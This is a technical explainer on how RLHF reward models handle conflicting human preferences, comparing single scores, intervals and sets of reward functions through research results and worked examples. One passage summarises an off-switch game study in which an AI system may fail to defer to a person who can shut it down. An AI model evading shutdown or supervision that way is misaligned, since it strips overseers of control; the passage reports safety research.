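# Single scores, intervals or sets of values in reward models trained on conflicting human preferences

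## How a reward model learns from people who disagree

A reward model is a machine-learning model, usually built from a large language model, that rates the outputs of an AI system. Developers train it on human judgments, most often comparisons in which a person reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then use its ratings to train the system that writes the replies. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a story is engaging.

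People who compare replies often disagree, and a single person may want two conflicting things from the same reply. A reward model trained on such judgments can return one number per reply, a range of numbers, or a separate value for each of several standards. Researchers have built all three kinds and disagree about which one suits conflicting preferences.

### From comparisons to a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players by having contractors compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 to produce OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote example replies to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the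 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict which of any two replies a contractor would prefer. Finally, the team trained the policy (the AI system, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability) to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version. During this last step, the policy learns about people's preferences only through the reward model's numerical score.

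The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x) for the score of reply x. The probability that a person prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))) = σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

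loss = −average of log σ(r(w) − r(l))

over all comparisons, where w is the reply the person preferred and l is the other one. A comparison adds about 0.13 to the sum when the preferred reply already leads by two points, and about 2.13 when it trails by two.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves each prediction the same. Comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant. Ouyang and colleagues chose this constant so that the replies written by the contractors had an average score of zero.

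The formula also gives two replies similar scores when people disagree about which is better. Suppose six people in ten prefer x to y. Taken alone, that pair fits best when x scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than y. The gap is the same whether every judge picks x 60% of the time or 60% of judges always pick x and the rest always pick y. An even split gives a gap of zero, and so does a crowd that finds the two replies equally good. Researchers use the term "hidden context" for anything that shaped a judgment but is not given to the reward model, such as who judged or by which criterion. A theorem about voting describes its effect on the fitted score.

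### Where the conflict comes from

Even trained, paid labelers often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed 72% of the time, against 50% by chance, and the researchers agreed among themselves no more often than the labelers did. Agreement was lower in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where labelers chose the best of four texts and chance agreement was 25%. The researchers matched the hired labelers 38% of the time on the sentiment task and 46% of the time on summaries.

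Some disagreement comes from people who want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels in two preference data sets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the divergent pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common cause, in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One reply was 356 words long and the other 53, and it's hard to call either preference a mistake. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32% of cases, and prompts that allowed two fair readings in 20% and 22%. These percentages are rough, since the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes.

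One person's preferences can also conflict. Ouyang and colleagues wanted replies that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and acknowledged that these aims clash when a user asks for something dangerous. They told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person, while following the instructions, could therefore prefer one reply when labelling and the other when evaluating.

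Instructions to annotators are themselves a source of conflict. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes it as general practice to give workers detailed instructions about which styles or values to prioritise. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected 40,476 comparisons for the chip maker NVIDIA from more than 6,400 annotators. Those who judged code had to check for comments and coding style, while those who judged multilingual samples had to penalise replies in the wrong language. The labels also differed between the two vendors that supplied annotators. One vendor's annotators mostly judged a reply clearly better or worse, while the other's tended to rate the two replies as nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their annotators differently, though easier prompts might also explain the difference. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports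 that NVIDIA later trained one reward model on this data combined with public votes from the website Chatbot Arena and a set of synthetic safety examples.

Some conflict is simply error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the choice is. Combining labels from several people removes some of this error. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the most common label among three labelers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. However, dropping the workers with the lowest agreement did not improve the reward model, which would be surprising if their dissent were mostly carelessness. Zhang and colleagues traced 14% and 24% of divergences to errors in the replies, which some annotators may have missed and others may have forgiven.

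*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from the judges' own beliefs and experience. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly separates random variation from systematic variation that a model could learn, but adds that the sources mix. For example, different groups may consistently interpret an ambiguous sentence in different ways. A label such as "second reply better" doesn't show which kinds of variation contributed to it.

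### Four answers, and the one that goes missing

A person comparing two replies can give one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or the two are incomparable. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) adopts this scheme from economics and builds a learning method around all four answers.

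Equality and incomparability are easy to confuse, but a small improvement to one option distinguishes them. If two replies are equally good, correcting a typo in one makes it the better reply. If one reply is frank but will hurt the reader and the other is gentle but leaves out the bad news, someone who can't rank them will probably still be unable to after a typo in the frank one is corrected. Drago and colleagues give two reasons why a judge might call a pair incomparable. The judge may lack information, face an ambiguous question or be confused, or may fully understand both options and find that each is better on something that matters.

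Most training pipelines have no place for the answer that two options can't be compared. Christiano and colleagues let contractors give this answer, but they left those pairs out of their database. The database stored the other pairs with a weight on each clip. A clear choice put all the weight on one clip, and a tie split it evenly, which pushes the two scores together.

The instructions to those contractors make the rule of discarding "can't tell" answers look more reasonable than its later reputation suggests. Contractors were to press "tie" if the clips looked about the same and "can't tell" if they could not follow what was happening, and to use "can't tell" as little as possible. In one task, a pendulum often swung off the side of the screen, and discarding a comparison loses nothing useful when the judge could not see the pendulum. Drago and colleagues object that practical systems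 discard such pairs without separating judges who could not follow the clips from judges who could not choose between conflicting objectives. When a judge refuses to choose between speed and safety in a self-driving car, they argue, the refusal shows exactly where the objectives conflict. How often real judges refuse for that reason is an empirical question.

Newer data sets tend not to let annotators choose a tie. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, of the kind Chatbot Arena uses, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude that makes annotators favor one response. He says almost everyone then reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley-Terry loss.

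The HelpSteer3 annotators chose from six grades, ranging from "much better" for one reply to "much better" for the other, or marked "neither response is valid". They could not record a tie or mark a pair as incomparable. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per pair and removed every pair for which any annotator chose "neither". For the rest, they kept the three labels closest to each other, discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded the average to a whole number. If five annotators answer −2, −2, +2, +2 and +3, where a plus favours the second reply, the procedure keeps the last three and records +2. The overall label does not reflect the two annotators who preferred the first reply. If three annotators answer −1, +1 and +1, the average rounds to zero, and Wang and colleagues leave such pairs out of reward model training.

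They defend the filter by arguing that wide disagreement suggests an overly subjective task or an annotator who missed something. That is fair as quality control, but the agreement they report, a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect), covers only the data that passed the filter. Zhang and colleagues restored the pairs that had been filtered out of the older HelpSteer2 data and measured 0.389. The two figures come from different data sets, and the second is based on ratings rather than direct comparisons, so the gap only suggests how much filtering raises agreement.

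### What developers do in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA still uses preference reward models, although much recent training relies on rewards that a program can verify, such as a passed software test. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the main stage of reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, and a separate RLHF stage follows to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. The reward model in these projects is generative, a language model that writes out its verdict. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA trained it to produce a helpfulness score for each of two replies and a ranking of the pair. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same type of reward model to compare every pair of replies that the policy produced for a prompt, and then aggregated the results into rewards.

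The most recent of these reports, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), covers a chat-focused "teacher" model that NVIDIA trained primarily with RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. The reward model scores each reply on several rubrics, and NVIDIA takes the mean of those scores. Combining rewards into one number is called scalarisation. For models that handle images as well as text, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) also describes a single-number scorer trained on annotated pairs as the standard design, although its own method doesn't use annotators.

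Nearly all of this evidence comes from NVIDIA. Lambert considers its HelpSteer releases the best examples of open preference data with a published method, and describes industrial RLHF as otherwise closed. Little is known about how other large developers handle a judge who cannot choose.

### Three things a reward model can return

A single score, also called a scalar reward, is one real number per output, so any two outputs must compare as higher, lower or equal. Bradley-Terry training on pooled comparisons produces a single score, and scalarisation combines several scores into one. Reinforcement learning developed around clearly defined goals, and in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) see a conflict between its assumptions and the reduction of many people's desires to one function.

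An interval consists of a lower and an upper value for each output, with no record of which person or criterion gave which value. It summarises a reward distribution, which is a probability distribution over scores for one output. Zhang and colleagues trained such distributions to capture how much users differ about a reply. An interval can also represent uncertainty from limited data, which more comparisons would remove. Christiano and colleagues used something like this in 2017. They trained several reward predictors, asked contractors about the clips on which the predictors differed most, and used the average prediction as the policy's reward.

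A set of reward functions consists of several scoring functions, and the same functions score every output. One function might stand for a group of people, another for a criterion such as truthfulness. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes an early version, with three reward models for different categories of error. One output dominates another if it scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. An output is undominated if no available alternative dominates it, and the undominated outputs form the Pareto front. If neither of two outputs dominates the other and their scores differ, they are incomparable under the set, which is how Drago and colleagues model the fourth answer.

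The example below shows the three outputs side by side. Two groups of equal size score five replies to the same prompt. The scores are invented, and for now we assume that a point means the same thing in both groups.

| Reply | Single score (average) | Interval | Pair of values (group 1, group 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | [2, 8] | (8, 2) |
| A+ | 5.5 | [2.5, 8.5] | (8.5, 2.5) |
| B | 5 | [3, 7] | (3, 7) |
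| C | 6.5 | [4, 9] | (4, 9) |
| D | 5 | [5, 5] | (5, 5) |

Reply A+ is reply A with a small improvement that both groups notice. A and B have the same average score, so the improvement puts A+ above B. When the two groups' values are kept as a pair, A and B are incomparable, and so are A+ and B, because group 2 still gives B a 7 and A+ only a 2.5.

The intervals depend on the assumption that the groups' scores share a common scale. Adding 3 to every score from group 2 changes the interval for D from [5, 5] to [5, 8], even though the Bradley-Terry formula still predicts the same choices within that group.

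## The case for a single score

Defenders of a single score claim that even when people disagree, any decision about how to handle the disagreement, whether it weights two groups or puts one aim ahead of another, reduces to one number per reply. They also claim that a model can easily learn this number from comparisons.

### Consistent preferences and utility

The oldest support for this view is a theorem about preferences between gambles, by the founders of game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate its four conditions:

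- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, ranks x at least as high as z.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

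A person's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when some function u gives each outcome a number and the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of u. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and its unit, as with temperature scales.

Bowling and colleagues use the theorem to examine the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Under the four conditions such a reward always exists, because the reward for each step can be set to the change in utility that the step causes, but it may depend on everything that happened before. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. In its simplest form, this condition requires that a person who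 faces two equally likely histories does not care which of them begins with some extra step.

The fifth condition explains some earlier counterexamples. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that no step-by-step reward can express certain tasks. One such task is to take different actions in two states, where it doesn't matter which action is taken in which state. Bowling and colleagues show that this task violates the fifth condition. A reward model that rates finished replies takes the whole reply as input, so the first four conditions matter most for such models.

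Bowling and colleagues consider a self-driving taxi that should balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They accept that a reward with several components can express goals that a single number cannot, but reply that these additional goals violate at least one of the conditions. One such goal is to maximise one reward while keeping the expected value of another above a limit. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble can bring one that was below the limit above it, which can reverse the preference between the two. Independence rules out such reversals. One could equally conclude that independence is too strict, since "as fast as possible within the safety limit" is an ordinary instruction.

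Completeness is the condition most likely to fail when judges are torn. The theorem shows that preferences have a utility function if they are complete and meet the other conditions, but not that anyone's preferences are or should be complete. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference, and point to versions of the theory that drop completeness. The theorem also describes a single consistent agent, and a group's combined preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent.

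### Acting, and training

A more practical argument is that a system has to send the user one reply, even if the judges could not rank the candidates. In the running example, group 1 scores reply A+ at 8.5 and reply C at 4, while group 2 scores them at 2.5 and 9. A+ has the higher weighted average only if group 1 gets more than 59% of the weight. A system that sends A+ therefore behaves as if someone had chosen such a weight, so its developers might as well choose it deliberately.

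This is a good argument for making tradeoffs explicit. It's a weaker argument for giving a reward model a single score, because a separate rule, the user or a random draw could settle the choice instead.

Single scores are also convenient to train. For one comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(d), where d is the preferred reply's lead. Its second derivative, e^d / (1 + e^d)², is always positive, so the loss is convex and has no false minimum. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that adding a small penalty on large scores leaves exactly one best set of scores. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that without the penalty, the best scores are unique up to an added constant if every reply wins at least one comparison against every other. The loss is generally not convex in the weights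 of the neural network that produces the scores, but the best scores are still well defined.

Real preference data covers far fewer than all possible pairs of replies, and a reply typically appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, where 130 models had played more than 26,000 matches each on average. The reward model can still learn because it scores replies by their features, so a judgment about one reply affects the scores of similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a network trained this way approaches the true reward, up to an added constant, as data accumulates.

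They also argue that a reward model can pick the best of several candidate replies by ranking them correctly, without recovering the true reward. This is a much weaker requirement for a single score, although a policy trained with a penalty for drifting from its starting point also responds to the size of the gaps between scores. Both arguments assume that a true reward exists. When two groups want different things, we have to ask how the fitted score ranks the replies.

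### The order the score produces

Siththaranjan and colleagues answer this with a theorem. Let p(a, b) be the share of judgments that prefer a to b, counting a comparison of a reply with itself as one half. The Borda count of a reply among n replies is

BC(a) = (1/n) × the sum of p(a, b) over all replies b,

or the average chance that it beats a randomly chosen reply. Voting theorists know this as an election rule. The theorem states that if all pairs are equally likely to come up and the model is free to give each reply any score, then Bradley-Terry training scores a above b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b).

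The reason is visible in the condition for a minimum of the loss. Leaving aside the small penalty, the fitted scores r must satisfy

sum of σ(r(a) − r(c)) over the other replies c = sum of p(a, c) over the other replies c

for every reply a. The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. A reply with more wins therefore needs a higher score.

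Suppose group 1 makes up 55% of the judges and group 2 the other 45%, and every judge picks the reply they score higher. The last column below gives the Bradley-Terry scores that fit these choices, with D's score set to zero.

| Reply | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average utility | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 8.5 | 2.5 | 5.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 6.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
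| D | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| A | 8 | 2 | 5.30 | 0.43 | −0.29 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 4.80 | 0.37 | −0.55 |

C has the highest average, but the Borda count and the fitted score both rank A+ first. They also rank D above A, although A has the higher average.

Another result in the same paper explains the difference. The Borda count converts each person's scores into percentiles among the available replies, then averages the percentiles. Moving from A+ to C lowers group 1's score by 4.5 points and raises group 2's by 6.5. In percentile terms, group 1 drops from its first choice to its fourth and group 2 rises from its fourth choice to its first. Both changes count as 0.6, so the larger group prevails, whereas on average utility group 1 would need 59% of the judges before A+ overtook C.

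Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The minority who need the grant care about it far more, but their comparisons get no extra weight, so the chatbot is trained to mention the grant less. The researchers add that giving more weight to stronger preferences could also be dangerous, because it would cater to the people with the most extreme ones.

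The score also depends on which other replies are in the pool. In an example from the paper's proofs, 60% of people value reply a at 10 and the others value it at 0. Reply b is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the others, and everyone values reply c at 2. Reply a has the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the other replies. It would rank first in a pool of only a and b, but adding c puts b ahead, by 0.60 to 0.57, because 90% of people prefer b to c.

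Annotators can also manipulate Borda counts by answering strategically. If everyone in group 2 claimed to prefer A to A+, the Borda count of A+ would fall to 0.54 and C would win with 0.57. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider such manipulation a less pressing concern when there are very many possible replies and the result is a scoring rule, not a single winner. An annotator who sees only a few pairs would find it hard to work out which false answer would produce the result they want.

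In a small simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their number to everyone, and options above 0.8 were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability. Average utility therefore rose steadily across the whole range, but the Borda count fell sharply at 0.8. The scores learned by ordinary preference training followed the Borda count.

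### When a single score recovers the average

The two orders don't always differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted score ranks replies by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent from one reply to another and follow the same distribution for every reply (with a mild condition on its shape). These assumptions describe random slips by people who basically agree reasonably well, but they don't hold for two groups with opposed tastes like those in the example, who deviate by several points in opposite directions on A+ and C and not at all on D.

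A second theorem shows that no training method can, in general, recover the average from the same comparisons. Its proof needs only two replies. Suppose reply a is worth 0 to everyone, while b is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, so b has the higher average. In a second population, b is worth 1 to one half and −3 to the other, so a has the higher average. Both populations split evenly between a and b, so even unlimited comparisons would look the same. The information needed to find the average is therefore missing from the comparisons themselves, and using a single score does not cause the loss.

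Ratings do contain it. If people rate each reply on a scale and a model learns to predict the ratings by least squares, the best prediction for each reply is its mean rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in a few lines. In the example, such a model would return the averages in the table and rank C first. Using ratings is probably the best way to defend single scores, because it keeps the scalar output and changes only what the judges are asked.

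Averaging requires ratings from different people to share a unit. Suppose group 2 used only the lower half of the scale, so that all its scores were half as large. The average for C would fall to 4.23 and the average for A+ to 5.24, which reverses their order. The Borda count would stay the same, since halving the scores leaves group 2's choices unchanged. Using the Borda count therefore avoids the problem of scale, but the developer loses the information about strength of preference that ratings can provide.

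### Majority cycles

Some sets of preferences fit no ranking at all. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, give the classic case, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Three judges rank three replies as follows:

- Judge 1: x, then y, then z.
- Judge 2: y, then z, then x.
- Judge 3: z, then x, then y.

Suppose three judges each rank x, y and z consistently, but two prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. No single score can agree with all three majorities, because it would need r(x) > r(y) > r(z) > r(x).

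The same conflict shows up in the Bradley-Terry formula. A two-thirds majority corresponds to a lead of log 2, or about 0.69 points. The three leads around the circle should therefore add up to 2.08, but the differences between three scores, taken in order around a circle, always add up to zero. So the best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

Xiao and colleagues cite a 2025 result that, with only three labelers, the chance of at least one such cycle approaches certainty as the number of replies grows. This result gives little evidence about whether a cycle affects the best replies, or how often real judges produce one. If the judges form two groups and everyone within a group ranks the replies the same way, as in the running example, there can't be a cycle, because the larger group wins every pair the two groups dispute.

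### Two sources of error

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask how much of a reward model's error comes from preferences that no score could fit. A reward model first converts a prompt and reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes the score from it. Two replies with the same embedding must receive the same score. Dong and colleagues compare the model's loss with the lowest possible loss, that of a predictor that knows the true share of judges who prefer each reply in every pair. They prove that the excess splits exactly into two parts:

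excess loss = average of KL(p, p̃) + average of KL(p̃, q).

Here p is the true share, p̃ is the share after averaging over pairs that have the same embedding, and q is the share the scores predict. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability approximates another. The first part, the embedding loss, measures what the embedding leaves out. The second part, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any single score.

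A finer embedding reduces the embedding loss, but it can increase the agreement cost by separating replies whose comparisons form a cycle. Dong and colleagues show this with a three-way cycle like the one above. A coarse embedding gives two of the three replies the same representation, and the averaged preferences become even splits, which equal scores fit perfectly. A finer embedding separates all three replies and exposes the cycle. The excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison in both cases, but it is all embedding loss with the coarse embedding and all agreement cost with the finer one.

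The paper concludes that a richer representation can make a reward model worse. In tests on synthetic data and on human preferences about jokes and sushi, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the embedding grew, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size. The theory explains the rise in agreement cost but not the intermediate minimum. If a finer embedding keeps everything in the coarser one, a scorer can ignore the added detail and reproduce the old scores, so its best achievable loss can't increase. Limited data, imperfect fitting or the theorem's cap on score differences could account for the minimum. Splitting the total into embedding loss and agreement cost is therefore better evidence that some error remains under any single score than that developers should prefer coarse embeddings.

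A single score can fit people's preferences poorly even when the majorities don't form a cycle. In the running example, the majorities are entirely consistent and everyone prefers A+ to A, but the fitted scores predict that only 70% will. Widening the gap between the two scores would worsen the predictions for closely contested pairs. The resulting excess loss is about 0.10 per comparison, more than in the three-way cycle.

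### What majority guarantees add

Xiao and colleagues set out to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though it violates many of voting theorists' standards. One standard is that a reply that beats every other reply in a head-to-head majority vote, called a Condorcet winner, should come first. Reply a in the three-reply example above was a Condorcet winner, but Borda counting put it second. Another standard is that if the majorities form a consistent ranking, the scores should reproduce it.

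Dong and colleagues find that RLHF meets both standards when only one labeler judges each pair. The recorded share of labelers who prefer a reply is then always 0 or 1, and a reply that wins all its comparisons has the highest possible Borda count. If several labelers judge a pair, developers can get the same guarantee by replacing their labels with the majority verdict before training. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat. Dong and colleagues also mention a 2026 method by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweights the training loss to satisfy a majority standard.

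The condition about single labelers matches common practice, but it makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" for a pair is then one person's judgment. If someone from group 2 judges A+ against C, C wins that pair unanimously in the data.

Training on majority labels can move a score further from average utility. In the running example, group 1 wins every disputed pair, so this training would produce group 1's ranking of A+, A, D, C, B. Reply C, which has the highest average utility, would drop from second place to fourth. A defender of single scores therefore has to say whether it matters more to meet the majority standards or to track average utility.

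Dai and Fleisig warn against taking the standards of elections too literally. An election chooses among a fixed list of candidates, and voters are often assumed to rank all of them. A reward model must score replies that nobody has seen, using judgments from people who each saw a small sample. Dai and Fleisig also reject the view that Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility result about voting, makes direct public input hopeless. The properties an aggregation method needs depend on its purpose, so failing a voting standard is not in itself a reason to abandon the single score.

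### How much average utility training can lose

If the purpose is to satisfy users on average, a natural measure of the loss is the one Gölz and colleagues use, which divides the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the trained policy. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users might get a third of the average utility that was possible.

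In their model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The number β sets how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 5, a user picks a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 in 99.3% of cases. If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible replies, even with unlimited data. At β = 5 this is about 2.5.

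The proof relies on the fact that choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. Suppose about a fifth of users value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special reply at 0 and the others at 0.1 each. With β = 5, the minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the probability of a choice only about four times as far from even (49 percentage points against 12). The two groups therefore cancel out, and every pair of replies splits evenly. The special reply has an average utility of 0.2 and the others 0.08, but the comparisons give no way to identify it.

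This limit applies to every method, with or without a single score, and RLHF does worse than the limit. When no constraint keeps the policy near its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the expression above (6.4 at β = 5). For large β, it is at least about β, which is twice the limit.

A limit on drift can make the loss grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three replies in which nearly all comparisons involve reply c, so the fitted scores are accurate for c but poor for choosing between a and b. But the starting policy hardly ever produces c, and the limit on drift prevents it from learning to. The policy must therefore choose between a and b, and the scores rank b higher although a is far better on average. If the pairs are drawn in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper bound for a given β.

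Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative method, achieves the best possible guarantee in all these settings. It trains the policy directly on how often one reply beats another, so it can handle cyclic preferences and doesn't need a score for each reply. This guarantee is the clearest theoretical result against the single score, since both methods use the same comparisons.

These are worst cases, and they don't establish how large β is for real users. The exponential case also depends on a mismatch between the replies people compared and the replies the policy can produce. Developers commonly reduce this mismatch by having people compare replies from the model they are about to train. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions are the same, where they know only the milder lower bound.

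The limit on all methods also has an exception when each user answers two or more comparisons. A method that tracks which answers came from the same person might then detect the minority that cares so much about the special reply. RLHF can't benefit from this, because its reward model pools the comparisons without tracking who made them.

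## The case for an interval or a spread of scores

A single score can hide important differences. In the running example, replies A and D both average 5, although the two groups agree completely about D and are six points apart on A. A reply unlike anything in the training data could also score 5, because the reward model had little relevant data to base a score on. Supporters of intervals argue that a reward model should distinguish these cases by returning either a range that shows how reliable the score is or a distribution that shows how widely people's judgments vary.

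Small changes to a reward model can be enough to produce an interval or a spread of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues changed only the last layer of theirs, so that it produced two or ten numbers instead of the usual one. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, attached a small network to a finished reward model to estimate a distribution over its scores. The network was less than 3% of the reward model's size, and the reward model needed no retraining. Both methods work on ordinary comparisons, with no record of who made them or by which criterion, so developers can apply them to existing data.

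Safety is another argument for representing uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a game in which an AI system can act, do nothing, or leave the decision to a person who can switch it off. The system learns what the person wants from the person's choices. The paper proves that the system is always willing to defer to a fully rational person. If the person makes mistakes, the system stays under supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about what the person wants. Modelling this uncertainty does not guarantee that the system stays under supervision, and the result concerns one person's aims, not disagreement among many people.

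### What the width of an interval can mean

Researchers use intervals for at least three things, one of which is to represent uncertainty from limited data. This uncertainty shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) show this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, using a simulation with a known true reward. For one option, the average length of a 95% confidence interval fell from 0.42 with 200 comparisons to 0.28 with 400 and 0.22 with 600.

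Disagreement between judges doesn't necessarily shrink with more data. If half the judges score reply A at 8 and the other half at 2, a million more comparisons will only confirm that the spread is real. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that their distributions represent this kind of variation, so even unlimited data need not reduce them to a single value.

An interval can also represent the smallest difference a person can notice. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce illustrated this in 1956 with several hundred cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anyone can tell the first from the last. Neighbouring cups therefore can't be treated as equally good, because that would make the first cup as good as the last.

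Luce's solution, the semiorder, adds a threshold δ to the usual rule. A person prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ.

Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and three replies are worth 5, 5.3 and 5.6 to a judge. The judge prefers the last reply to the first, but can't separate the middle one from either. These answers still imply that the middle reply is better than the first, because the judge prefers the last reply to the first but not to the middle one.

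A threshold also complicates the small-improvement test for incomparability. If two replies are both worth 5, improving one by 0.2 leaves this judge undecided, even though nothing about the replies conflicts. Improving it by 0.5 would make the judge prefer it, whereas improving A by 0.5 left it incomparable with B.

Peter Fishburn, a decision theorist, generalised the semiorder in 1970 by letting the threshold depend on the option:

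u(x) > u(y) + δ(y).

Suppose each option has an interval from u to u + δ, where δ can differ between options, and a person prefers x to y only when the whole interval for x lies above the whole interval for y. Fishburn called the result an interval order. Letting the width vary seems realistic for a reward model, since a long essay is probably harder to judge precisely than a one-line answer.

In any interval order, a person who prefers a to b and c to d must also prefer a to d or c to b. The interval for a lies entirely above the one for b, and the interval for c lies entirely above the one for d, so whichever of a and c has the higher lower end must lie above both b and d.

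The condition can show when intervals don't explain a judge's indecision. For example, a judge might prefer one reply to another only when both groups would. She prefers A+ to A and C to B. But she doesn't prefer A+ to B, because group 2 rates B higher, and she doesn't prefer C to A, because group 1 rates A higher. These answers break the condition, so no choice of intervals can reproduce them, even if the thresholds vary.

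### Bounds for uncertainty from limited data

*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares several ways of estimating uncertainty from limited data. Each method gives a reply x a score r(x) and an uncertainty u(x) (here u no longer stands for utility). A constant β sets how much uncertainty to allow on either side:

lower(x) = r(x) − β × u(x)
upper(x) = r(x) + β × u(x)

These bounds imply bounds on the probability that a person prefers x to y. The highest plausible value combines the top of the interval for x with the bottom of the interval for y, and the lowest combines the opposite ends:

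σ(lower(x) − upper(y)) ≤ P(x preferred to y) ≤ σ(upper(x) − lower(y)).

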